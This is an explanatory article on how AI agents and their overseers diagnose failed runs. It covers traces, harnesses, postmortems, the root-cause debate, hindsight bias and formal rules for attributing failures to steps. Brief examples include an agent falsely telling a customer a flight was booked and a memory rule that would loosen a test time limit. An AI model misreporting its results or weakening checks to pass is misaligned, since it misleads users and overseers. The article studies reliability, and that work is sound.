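# How AI Agents Diagnose the Causes of Their Own Failures

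## What self-diagnosis by an AI agent involves

In self-diagnosis, an AI agent tries to determine why it failed at a task, or another AI model does so by reading the record of the agent's work. The purpose is usually to change a prompt, a tool, some code or a stored note so that the same failure does not happen again. Programmers have debugged software this way for decades, but unlike other software, a failed agent can write an explanation of its own failure on request. That explanation can be wrong and still read as well as a correct one.

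### Agents, harnesses, runs and traces

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it, called the harness. The model alone only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds the results back to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic LLM (large language model) as an LLM plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when the work may stop. A fault can therefore be in the model, in the harness or in how the two work together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

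A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A trace, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in a run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step of a trace into the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it actually takes and the environment's response. When an agent works on an issue in a software project, the trace often exceeds 40 steps. The trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), most of which are irrelevant to any one failure.

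The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, because language models generate text partly at random. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, according to Anthropic's guide. Some of such an agent's failures may have no more specific explanation than chance.

### One timeout, several possible causes

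Suppose a company asks a coding agent to write a function that removes duplicate customer records. The agent reads the existing code, writes the function and a test for it, and runs the test. The test stops with a timeout error after 30 seconds.

The agent's own code may be slow. If the function compares every record with every other, a file of 20,000 records takes about 200 million comparisons, while a lookup table would need about 20,000 lookups. Or perhaps the server was overloaded, and the same code would have finished in four seconds at a quieter time. It is also possible that the person who wrote the instruction wanted a function for small daily batches but did not say so, and the agent tested it on the company's entire archive.

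| Candidate cause | Evidence that would support it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Slow code | On an idle machine, running time still climbs steeply as the file grows | Rewrite the function with a lookup table |
| Overloaded server | The unchanged code passes once the other jobs have finished | Run the test again, or on another machine, and leave the code alone |
| Vague instruction | The person who set the task confirms that only small batches matter | State the batch size in the instruction and test at that size |

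All of these are plausible. Huo and colleagues observe that a developer looking at a failed run may be unable to tell whether it came from a genuine defect, a sampling artifact, an environmental condition or some interaction of these. Even published tests of agents sometimes contain vague instructions. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the automatic check accepted only one location. An agent could fail such a task without making a mistake. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent.

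The causes can also combine. A run may exceed the limit because the code is somewhat slow, the server is somewhat busy, and the file is larger than necessary, even though no two of these would have been enough.

### From failure to fix

Diagnosis and repair fall into five stages: notice the failure, gather the record, name a cause, change something, and check the change. Papers divide the process differently. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses four stages (diagnose, propose, validate, deploy), while Huo and colleagues describe capturing traces, analyzing failures, and turning the diagnosis into a fix.

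A timeout is easy to notice because it produces an error message, but many agent failures produce none. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tells the customer at the end of its run that the flight is booked, when the airline's database contains no reservation. A run can also be scored as a failure when the agent made no mistake to diagnose. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, "failed" a booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had foreseen.

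The record an agent gathers limits the rest of its diagnosis. The trace of the timeout contains the function, the command that ran the test and the error message. It contains the load on the server only if the harness logs it, and without that figure the agent can't rule out the server as the cause.

Most of the research deals with the stage of naming the cause. *GUARD* (2026), a method for improving harnesses automatically, includes a prompt that tells a model to diagnose the "dominant behavioral failure mode" from execution traces and a failure report "before designing anything". The model must then propose exactly one change to the harness that removes this failure. Diagnosing before designing is sensible, but the prompt assumes that a change to the harness can remove the failure. If a temporarily overloaded server caused the failure, a model following this prompt may still propose a new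 rule for the agent.

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, consider a nearly identical case. They argue that a single failed run mixes random slips, such as a one-off tool timeout, with structural bugs in the harness, and that an agent reflecting on that run alone cannot separate the two. The agent then writes overly specific rules, some against failures that never happened, and these clutter its instructions. Their remedy is to compare many runs and act on what recurs. This is a good remedy when many runs exist, but an agent halfway through a customer's job has only the current one.

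Changes differ in how long they last. Rewriting the slow function fixes only the current job. A note in the agent's memory that reads "raise the time limit when tests time out" affects every later job, including those where the limit was the only check keeping a slow function from reaching paying customers. Huo and colleagues distinguish repair within a task from lessons that persist across tasks. A mistaken diagnosis does more harm when it becomes a persistent lesson.

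A test that passes after a change can seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the server caused the failure, but the agent blames its own code, rewrites the function and reruns the test ten minutes later. By then the other jobs on the server have finished and the test passes, as it would have with the old code. Running the old code again alongside the new would have exposed the error with just one more test.

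### Who diagnoses, and when

A diagnoser is whatever names the cause of a failure. It can be a person, and for most of the history of software it was. When a model does the job, the literature often says that the agent "reflects" or "self-diagnoses" without making clear which of several arrangements it means:

- The same model in the same conversation. Everything it wrote on the way to the failure is still in front of it, including the reasoning behind the choice that may have been wrong.
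- A fresh copy of that model. It has the same training, and so the same knowledge and the same gaps, but it begins a new conversation and reads the trace as a document.
- A different model, which may be stronger or weaker than the agent's own and has been through different training.

In the timeout example, suppose the agent remarked early on that the server seemed slow. If the same model is diagnosing the failure in the same conversation, that remark is part of its own reasoning. A fresh copy that reads the full trace also sees the remark, but as a claim in a log. A different model might immediately recognize that the all-pairs comparison is slow, or it might know less about databases than the agent did.

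Published systems distinguish self-diagnosis from outside diagnosis in different ways. Shah and Kathrotia contrast a "same-model self-loop" with an external optimizer. Their distinction depends on which model does the diagnosis, so a self-loop can use either a fresh copy of the agent's model or a continuing conversation. They consider the self-loop effective when the agent already runs on a capable coding model, and recommend a stronger outside model for small or specialized agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) focuses on context instead. It describes a grader that judges an agent's output in its own context window (the text a model has before it at one time), "so it isn't influenced by the agent's reasoning". Shared abilities and shared context are separate concerns, so a result about one arrangement can't be assumed to apply to another.

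Diagnosis can take place during the run or after it. During the run, the agent can still investigate by checking the processor load, timing the function on a smaller file or asking the customer what batch size to expect. Wink, a system described by Huo and colleagues, classifies misbehavior in live runs and steers the agent back on course. After the run, the diagnoser has the complete trace and the final outcome, but the server's condition at the moment of the timeout is lost unless something recorded it. In Reflexion, an early and influential method, the agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and keeps it in memory for the next one.

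### A step, a component or a mechanism

Explanations of a failure can vary in depth. One kind names the step that caused it, such as the step where the agent wrote a faulty function. Researchers call this failure attribution, and when several agents cooperate, it means naming both the agent and the step. This is hard because the step where an error appears is rarely the one that introduced it. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, after many other decisions based on it.

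A diagnoser may instead name a component, meaning a part of the system that somebody could change, such as the model, the test tool, the memory or the written instructions. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) connects steps with components by tracing a failure to the responsible steps and to layers of the harness, then making a limited change there. Shah and Kathrotia offer a rule for deciding whether the harness or the model is at fault. If the model works out the right fix but the editing tool rejects its format, or the run ends before the tests start, the harness is at fault. If the tools work cleanly in every retry and every run still fails on the substance of the problem, the model has reached its limit, and the system should not change the harness. In the timeout example, a diagnoser would check whether the agent ever wrote that it should use a lookup table. If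 it did, but the edit never reached the file, a better prompt about efficient code would not help.

The fullest answer explains what went wrong, under what condition, and what would have prevented it. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires each explanation to include the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurs, the condition that triggers it, and a correction. The paper gives the example of a missing report. The agent may have found the computation too hard, or it may have finished the computation and stopped without saving the file. These two causes need different fixes. For slow code in the timeout case, the action is comparing all pairs, the point is when the agent writes the function, the trigger is a file with many thousands of records, and the correction is the lookup table.

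The trigger is the valuable part of a diagnosis because, unlike a step number alone, it can be used to predict when the agent will make the same mistake again. If large files trigger the mistake, the agent should repeat it with a large file of invoices or library loans. Huang and colleagues build new tasks on this principle and run the agent on them.

### Why the question has become practical

People now give agents long jobs and check on them less often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes a later OpenAI study in which agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks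 of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, so the agent still failed or needed a person on about two thirds of them. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone. People outside AI laboratories also delegate long tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had given it work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

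Some systems have begun to act on their own diagnoses. Anthropic's managed agents have a feature called dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful habits and revises the agents' memory. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it can read up to 100 sessions at a time and builds a new memory while leaving the original intact. Developers can review the changes or let them take effect automatically. Other systems, of the kind that Shah and Kathrotia survey, rewrite parts of their own harness. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, argues that such efforts lack direction without reliable diagnosis. After a failure, an agent may edit its own memory before any person has read its explanation. The value of the edit then depends on how often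 the agent names the right cause, how anyone can tell, and what happens when it is wrong.

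## Postmortems and the dispute over root causes

Long before language models could diagnose failures, engineers at software companies wrote postmortems, which investigate an incident and record its timeline, causes and follow-up actions. A postmortem often names a root cause, the condition that the investigators take to be the origin of the failure. Some safety researchers argue that complex failures have no single origin, so searching for one is misleading. The same problem arises when an AI diagnoser is instructed to name one cause, such as the "dominant" failure in the GUARD prompt.

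### How a postmortem works

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes how the engineers who keep the company's online services running decide which incidents require a postmortem. They set the criteria before any incident happens, so a team can't decide afterwards that an embarrassing outage was too small to write up. Common triggers are downtime that users notice, any loss of data, a slow recovery, and an on-call engineer having to step in, for example to undo a release. A monitoring failure also counts, since it usually means a person had to discover the problem by hand.

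The engineers then collect the evidence in a shared document that colleagues can edit and comment on. They record what happened and when, how it affected users, and what people did to contain the damage. Slides from Conf42 (2022), an engineering conference, reproduce Google's teaching example, an invented outage of a Shakespeare search engine. After a new sonnet is discovered, a rush of searches takes the service down for 66 minutes, and an estimated 1.21 billion queries are lost. Under "Root Causes", in the plural, the example gives a combination of exceptionally high load and a resource leak that occurred when searches failed. A Google engineer's slides for SRE MUC (2023), a meetup, mention triggers alongside root causes. In the Shakespeare example, the rush of searches would be the trigger, and the leak a fault already in the code.

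The postmortem then lists action items, each with an owner and an entry in the bug tracker so that others can see whether anybody has done it. Senior engineers review the draft to check whether the team kept the important data, assessed the full impact and went deep enough on the root cause, and whether the planned fixes are suitable and have the right priority. Google says, "An unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed." After the review, the team shares the document widely and files it in a repository, where engineers can look for patterns across incidents.

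Google writes blameless postmortems, a practice it took from health care and aviation. They describe the actions that led to an incident, on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. People who expect punishment hide their mistakes, so nobody learns from them. A company also can't "fix" people, as the chapter puts it, but it can fix systems and processes. At a company meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes, until he rolled it back. The audience applauded, and he received two bonuses from colleagues for his quick reaction.

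Google credits its postmortems with fewer outages and, in a chapter of its later workbook also called *Postmortem Culture*, blamelessness with more reliable systems. Google bases both claims on its own experience, without a comparison to teams that work differently.

### The five whys

Many teams use the five whys, a method best known from Toyota, to get from a timeline to a cause. An investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why about each answer until about the fifth, which becomes the root cause. Slides from a USENIX (2022) conference describe the strictest version, in which exactly five questions lead to exactly one root cause, but note that practice varies.

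The timeout in the previous section, where a coding agent's test ran past its 30-second limit, might produce this chain:

1. Why did the test fail? It ran for more than 30 seconds.
2. Why did it take so long? The function compared every record with every other.
3. Why did the agent write it that way? It expected small files.
4. Why did it expect small files? The instruction gave no batch size.
5. Why not? The company's form for assigning tasks has no field for it.

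The method is appealing because the chain leads from a symptom to something the company can change for every future task. But a colleague who answered the second question with "the server was busy" would have arrived at the schedule for nightly jobs, and the method has no rule for choosing between the two answers.

In a blog post, Tselovalnikov (2021) has two engineers apply the five whys to the same outage. Alice ends with a plan to restore the alert for processors running at 90% of capacity, so that someone can step in earlier next time. Bob, who wrote and switched on the feature that triggered the outage, traces it to an endless loop in the application's routine for freeing unused memory. Either of them could complete the postmortem with only their own findings and consider the investigation finished.

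The method is also popular in hospitals, and both the World Health Organization and England's National Health Service promote it. Card (2016) observes in *The problem with ‘5 whys’* that this popularity does not come from evidence that it works.

### Three faults that looked like one

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

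| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Prompt instruction to write briefly | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output | Poorer code |

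Each change affected a different share of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, uneven decline. At first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problem. No single change accounts for the whole period. An investigator who found the lower effort setting, reversed it on April 7 and stopped there would have seen complaints continue, and would naturally have concluded that the diagnosis was wrong rather than incomplete.

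The second change contained a bug. The harness normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The new code should have cleared that reasoning once, when a user returned to an old session, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, the agent kept working with less and less record of its own reasons. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, because the altered requests no longer matched the text the system had stored for reuse.

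This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own use of the product. It appeared only in old sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. The instruction to write briefly had also passed weeks of testing. Staff discovered its effect when they removed lines from the prompt to measure what each one did, using a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop.

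Willison (2026), commenting on the postmortem, points out that all three faults were in the harness, not the models. If a user in one of the damaged sessions had asked Claude why it kept repeating itself, Claude could have apologized convincingly for its carelessness. But it couldn't have seen the bug, because the missing reasoning was no longer in its context and the deletion had happened outside the conversation.

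Access to the source code helped one of two models find the bug. Anthropic later ran its automated code review on the changes that had introduced the bug, and supplied the other code needed to understand them. A fresh copy of Opus 4.6, one of the affected models, missed the bug, but the newer Opus 4.7 found it. This is only one case, and someone had already directed both models to the right code.

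Anthropic's follow-up actions address both the three faults and the conditions that let them reach users. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, its review tool will have access to more of the surrounding code, and it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt.

### The case against a single cause

The deletion bug reached customers because the code was faulty, some sessions sat idle for an hour, and the tests and reviews did not catch the combination. If any one of these had been absent, customers would have noticed nothing, yet Anthropic writes of confirming "the root cause", in the singular.

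Resilience engineering, a school of safety research, treats accidents of this kind as typical. Cook (1998), a physician, makes the argument in 18 short points in *How Complex Systems Fail*. Hospitals, power plants and transport systems are dangerous, so people surround them with defenses such as backup equipment, training and rules, which stop most faults. An accident therefore needs several small faults at once, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Cook concludes that naming a root cause is "fundamentally wrong", and that people do it because of a social need to blame something specific.

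If an accident required faults A, B and C, then removing any one of them would have prevented it. Asking whether the accident would have happened without a particular fault therefore can't single one out. The same problem arises in formal tests for the decisive step in an agent's run.

Cook also doubts that repairs made after an accident make a system safer. The mixture of hidden faults in a system changes constantly, so the identical accident was unlikely to happen again even without them. The new safeguards also add parts and connections, which create new ways to fail. The rules that pile up in a self-improving agent's prompt may also create new ways to fail.

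John Allspaw, an engineer, brought this argument to web services in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap. He writes that looking for the root cause of a failure is like looking for the root cause of a success. In the comments, readers applied the claim to the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. One listed a sequence that included strange weather, a frozen speed sensor, an autopilot that disconnected and pilots who held the nose up during a stall. Another replied that the pilots' action was the root cause, because a plane with enough altitude can recover from a stall by diving. Allspaw answered that preventing similar accidents depends on learning why climbing made sense to the pilots.

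Allspaw later criticized a textbook example of the five whys in *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (Kitchen Soap, 2014). In the example, a server fails because an engineer misused an obscure subsystem. The engineer did not know how to use it, and the chain continues to poor training and the manager responsible for it. It ends with people's shortcomings and includes almost nothing about how the work was going. At the time, the engineer thought the subsystem was being used correctly. Allspaw would ask "how" instead: how the engineer tested the code, how similar code had behaved before, how much time pressure there was. Such questions produce an account with several conditions, while each "why" allows only one answer, which then determines the next question.

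Allspaw draws on three safety researchers. Sidney Dekker treats human error as the start of an investigation and calls cause "something we construct, not find". Erik Hollnagel holds that investigators find what they look for, because their assumptions about accidents guide the search. Nancy Leveson notes that an investigator can always add an earlier event, but tends to stop at a familiar type of event, a departure from a standard, the first thing somebody can correct, or a politically acceptable explanation. Sometimes investigators stop because they run out of information. Following the researcher Jens Rasmussen, Leveson adds that investigations often end with an operator because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human. Language models present a similar difficulty, since a trace may show that the model wrote a slow function without showing why.

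Leveson's own model, STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control rather than explaining accidents as a chain of events. Investigators using it determine which limits on the system's behavior the managers, operators and software should have enforced, and why they did not. A STAMP investigation of the timeout would look at how the company sets time limits and shares its servers, as well as at the function.

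Dekker's claim needs a qualification. Investigators choose which causes to put in the report, but whether those causes were real is a question of fact. A test could show, for example, whether the harness deleted Claude's reasoning on every turn.

### Knowing how it ended

One part of the critique rests on experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to see it as more predictable than it was. Cook considers this bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents.

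In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. A control group read the account of the war and estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence saying that one of these outcomes had happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

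Fischhoff used four events in six versions of the experiment, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read an outcome thought it more probable than the control group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also weighed the evidence differently depending on which outcome they had read. Students who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution only after defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought this rather irrelevant.

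Warning people did not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points.

The effect has not appeared in every replication. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts. The 2021 attempt, with 890 participants, successfully replicated the second experiment and found a medium-sized effect (standardized difference of 0.60). The 2024 and 2025 attempts failed. These failures are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact figures, but they don't show that hindsight bias is imaginary, since more than 800 papers discuss it in fields from medical diagnosis to labor disputes.

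In a postmortem, hindsight bias can make a reasonable gamble look like an obvious mistake. Anthropic now calls its lower effort setting "the wrong tradeoff", but its tests before the release had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disliked the result, but whether the decision was careless depends on what the company knew in March.

Language models can make the related error of judging a decision by its outcome. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models on 256 invented jobs, each with two tools, one more reliable than the other. In the key condition, a scripted agent picks the more reliable tool, which fails by chance. A model reads this run and writes a lesson. A fresh copy of the model then chooses a tool for the next run, given the lesson, the full log of both tools' success rates and the result of the last run. The fresh copies chose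 the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases with the lesson and 0.4% with an irrelevant note in its place, so the lesson led to more bad choices than the news of the failure did.

The effect was much weaker when the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Without that statement, switching tools can be reasonable, since a recent failure may mean that something has broken. Nakayashiki also lowered the rate to 7.5% by adding three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand. A different instruction, which was the same after success and failure and explicitly allowed the writer to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. These were single choices between imaginary tools, so the percentages don't carry over to working agents, but they show a model basing a rule on a failure that was only bad luck.

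### What hospitals learned

*Rebuilding trust in just culture* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 health care organizations and programs in the United States, has required formal root cause analysis for serious incidents since 1995, but that researchers have not rigorously studied whether it works.

The available studies mostly examine what root cause analyses in hospitals recommend. Kellogg and colleagues, whose work the article summarizes, found that the analyses most often led to training and reinforcing existing policy. Redesigning a process is more likely to bring lasting change, but hospitals rarely did it. *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* cites the same work as finding that most proposed solutions were weak and unlikely to prevent future mistakes. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues,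 2017) criticizes the quality of many investigations, their openness to political interference, the poor safeguards they produce and the lack of working feedback. One practical reason for weak recommendations is that a hospital team may have little time and no authority to redesign anything, so it recommends what it can order, such as a course.

In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) examined two years of reports on serious incidents from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong, and graded the recommendations as strong, medium or weak. The grades are useful, but they only describe the type of recommendation. To learn whether an analysis prevented similar incidents, someone would have to count how often they happened afterwards, ideally comparing the results with hospitals that had not made the recommended change.

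*Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes a more encouraging case. MRSA is a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics, and the United Kingdom made root cause analysis a central part of its successful campaign against it. After every MRSA bloodstream infection linked to health care, the patient's clinical team had to find out what had happened, write an action plan and monitor it. A hospital elsewhere tried to copy the scheme in 2010 but failed at first because front-line staff did not take responsibility for it. The analyses succeeded only after the infection-control team took over, brought together everyone who had cared for the patient and asked the five whys in a non-punitive meeting. The British campaign also included other measures, so its success cannot be credited to root cause analysis alone. Still, the method is much better suited to a recognizable type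 of infection that recurs often enough to count than to a rare accident.

The hospital findings are mainly a criticism of the repairs. Investigators can identify a true cause and still respond with a reminder to be careful. The equivalent for an AI agent is a new instruction in its prompt to check the file size.

### In defense of naming causes

Defenders of root cause analysis reply that the method never required a single cause. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care, says the method assumes from the start that several causes combine to produce an event. One reader of Allspaw's post who trained in the nuclear industry around 1994 learned to expect two or three root causes, plus contributing ones. *Trolling the RCA* (2017), published on the website Patient Safety Solutions, also defends the method against Kellogg, Peerally and their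 colleagues, and says it is "not dead".

A root cause can be a choice about where to intervene. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, a study of a Scottish hospital, reports that a root cause is commonly defined as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. An accident can have several such elements. Another of Allspaw's readers had met colleagues who argued that if one action would have prevented an outage, its absence must be the root cause. The reader recognized that one action may be enough to prevent a disaster that had many causes.

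Cook's premises support this reply. If an accident required three faults together, removing any one of them prevents that accident from recurring, so a team can choose the easiest to fix. Cook would object that the same accident was unlikely to recur anyway, which is a reason to prefer fixing a fault that could contribute to many different accidents. In Anthropic's case, correcting the deletion code fixes one bug, while giving reviewers the surrounding code may prevent future ones.

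Teams also need a finite list of actions. A reader named Neil complained that Allspaw's advice was abstract and mostly told people what to avoid. At the companies where Neil had worked, sometimes nobody was watching the relevant metric. Allspaw replied that such companies should start by asking better questions, and he concedes in the post that the five whys can get people thinking. In *More five whys*, Vinson discusses a question from the product-development writer Donald Reinertsen about whether fixing a symptom or an intermediate cause is sometimes more expedient. If a customer is waiting, moving the test to an idle machine may be the right first step, provided that someone returns to the slow function later.

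This defense works for a team that has looked at several causes and picked one, but not for a team that stopped at the first cause it knew how to fix, which is one of the habits Leveson describes. The two teams' reports can look identical unless the teams also list the causes they decided not to act on.

### What an agent can take from the practice

Much of a postmortem's structure suits an agent. The agent's operators can decide beforehand which failures warrant investigation. The trace gives the order of events, and the harness can add times and server load. Google already automates part of this work for human teams, using data from the tools that engineers had open during an incident. An agent can link each claim in its diagnosis to a step in the trace, list contributing causes before choosing one, and put the follow-up actions in a bug tracker. A person should own those actions, because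 the agent's conversation may end before anyone checks them. Another model or a person can review the draft postmortem.

For some purposes a trace is better than an interview. Allspaw warns that people's memories are faulty and that nobody can rewind an incident like a video, but a complete trace contains the text the model was given at each step. The psychologist Gary Klein's questions for people after an incident include "What were you seeing?" and "What were you expecting to happen?" The trace contains the answer to the first question, but it contains the answer to the second only if the model wrote down its expectation at the time. If someone asks the same model later in the same conversation, the failure is already in its context when it answers.

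An investigator can avoid hindsight bias by using fresh copies of the model, which need never see the outcome, whereas Fischhoff's students could not forget it. The investigator can cut the trace just before the suspect decision and ask several copies what they would do, to find out whether the choice looked wrong at that point. The copies share the agent's gaps in knowledge, so their agreement would show that the choice was natural for that model, but not that it was good.

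The case for blameless postmortems partly applies to AI agents. An agent has no job to lose, but the people who work with it do, and they may hesitate to admit that they wrote a vague instruction or skipped a test. There is also a practical reason not to blame the agent, which is that a finding like "the instruction gave no batch size" gives people something to change, unlike "the model was careless."

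A trace doesn't include information that nobody entered into the system. In the timeout example, it doesn't show why the company set the limit at 30 seconds, whether the staff already knew that the server struggled at night, or how large a batch the customer really needed. An agent can ask the people involved, if it can reach them and they are willing to answer. After the Air France crash, a safety review panel learned things by talking to people that no flight recorder would have contained. Pilots and others repeatedly told the panel that line managers lacked the power to hold pilots accountable for improper actions. Some pilots also saw the airline's monitoring of flight data as a "policeman".

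## How the cause of an agent's failure is defined

To score diagnoses of failed runs, researchers need an answer key, which requires a rule for identifying the cause of each failure. A team writing a postmortem doesn't need such a rule, because it can list several causes and argue about which to act on. Most of the rules researchers use pick a single step, despite the objection from resilience engineering that complex failures have no single cause. The rules usually agree when a run contains only one error, but when it contains two, they can identify different causes or none.

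### The decisive step

Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the definition that most later work builds on. They introduced it with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. Let τ be the trace of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the action at step t with a correct one and call the resulting trace τ(t). Step t is decisive if the correction turns the failure into a success:

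Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

The cause of the failure is the earliest decisive step:

t* = min { t : Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. In the timeout example, t* would be the step where the agent wrote the slow function, provided that a fast function would have passed the test.

The formula doesn't specify what happens after the corrected step, so Zhang and colleagues adjust all later steps to be correct too. Annotators can then apply the definition by reading the trace, without predicting what the agent would have done next. But with this adjustment, correcting the first mistake in a run always produces a success, so the earliest decisive step is simply the first mistake. Taken literally, the definition would select even a harmless slip, such as a misspelled search that the agent immediately repeated correctly. Annotators can skip such slips only by using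 judgment that isn't in the formula.

Later papers often keep the formula without the assumption. *ReCast* (2026) leaves the history before step t unchanged, replaces the action at that step with a feasible correct one, and lets the system itself carry out the rest. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for mathematical reasoning and coding, looking for the earliest step at which some replacement, followed by a newly generated continuation, leads to a correct result. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) instead defines the cause as the earliest step that introduces "the error responsible" for the failure, which presupposes that only one error is responsible.

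### When failure becomes inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. They look for the point where rescue stopped being possible:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to catch invented facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues place the cause at the second agent's step, because the run could still have succeeded until then. The cause is instead the invention if Zhang's rule is read as picking out the first mistake.

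The step that annotators label as the cause depends on how they interpret "feasible". A language model might notice almost any of its mistakes later, so recovery is usually possible until the run ends or the agent does something irreversible. If annotators counted every such possibility as feasible, they would place most causes at the end of the run. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking whether a later component was explicitly responsible for checking and correcting the mistake. Annotators therefore need to know how the system divides its work, as well as what happened.

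In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) label 170 failed runs with the "first unrecoverable failure". Their annotation procedure describes this as the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover". The two wordings aren't equivalent, because an agent can fail to recover from a mistake it could have fixed. Both exclude mistakes the agent did fix. For one run, the Who&When benchmark lists as the cause a step after which the coordinating agent recovered by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only after a later error about a file the system had made up, and Barke and colleagues label that step instead.

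### A run with two errors

Suppose an agent makes error A at step 4 and error B at step 9.

In case one, either error alone is enough to make the run fail. An agent handling an order emails the customer the wrong price (A) and later ships the goods to an old address (B), and it can't undo either action.

In the second case, the run fails only if both errors occur. The agent skips the backup of a customer file (A) and later deletes the original (B). The missing backup would have done no harm if the agent had not deleted the original, and the agent could have restored the deleted file if it had made a backup.

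The table applies the single-correction test to both cases under three assumptions about the steps that follow. In the last row, the agent repeats B with probability 0.7 and makes no new errors.

| After the correction | Case one: either error is enough | Case two: both errors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps stay as recorded | Correcting A fails because B remains, and correcting B fails because A remains. No step is decisive. | Correcting either error succeeds. The earliest is A. |
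| Later steps are all correct | Correcting A succeeds. Correcting B fails. The cause is A. | Correcting either error succeeds. The earliest is A. |
| The same agent continues | Correcting A succeeds 30% of the time. Correcting B never succeeds. | Correcting either error succeeds. The earliest is A. |

If the later steps are kept as recorded, case one has two serious errors but no cause, because correcting either one alone still leaves the run failed. *DCFA* (2026) says that when no single correction would make the run succeed, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This works when the outcome is a matter of degree, such as money lost, but if the run can only pass or fail, neither correction reduces the failure and the two errors are tied.

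When the same agent continues the run, the answer in case one depends on the number of attempts. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if the run succeeds after at least one of several replacements, with the later steps executed afresh each time. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, A is identified in 30% of cases with one attempt, 83% with five and 97% with ten. Two careful teams could therefore label the same run differently because one had a larger computing budget.

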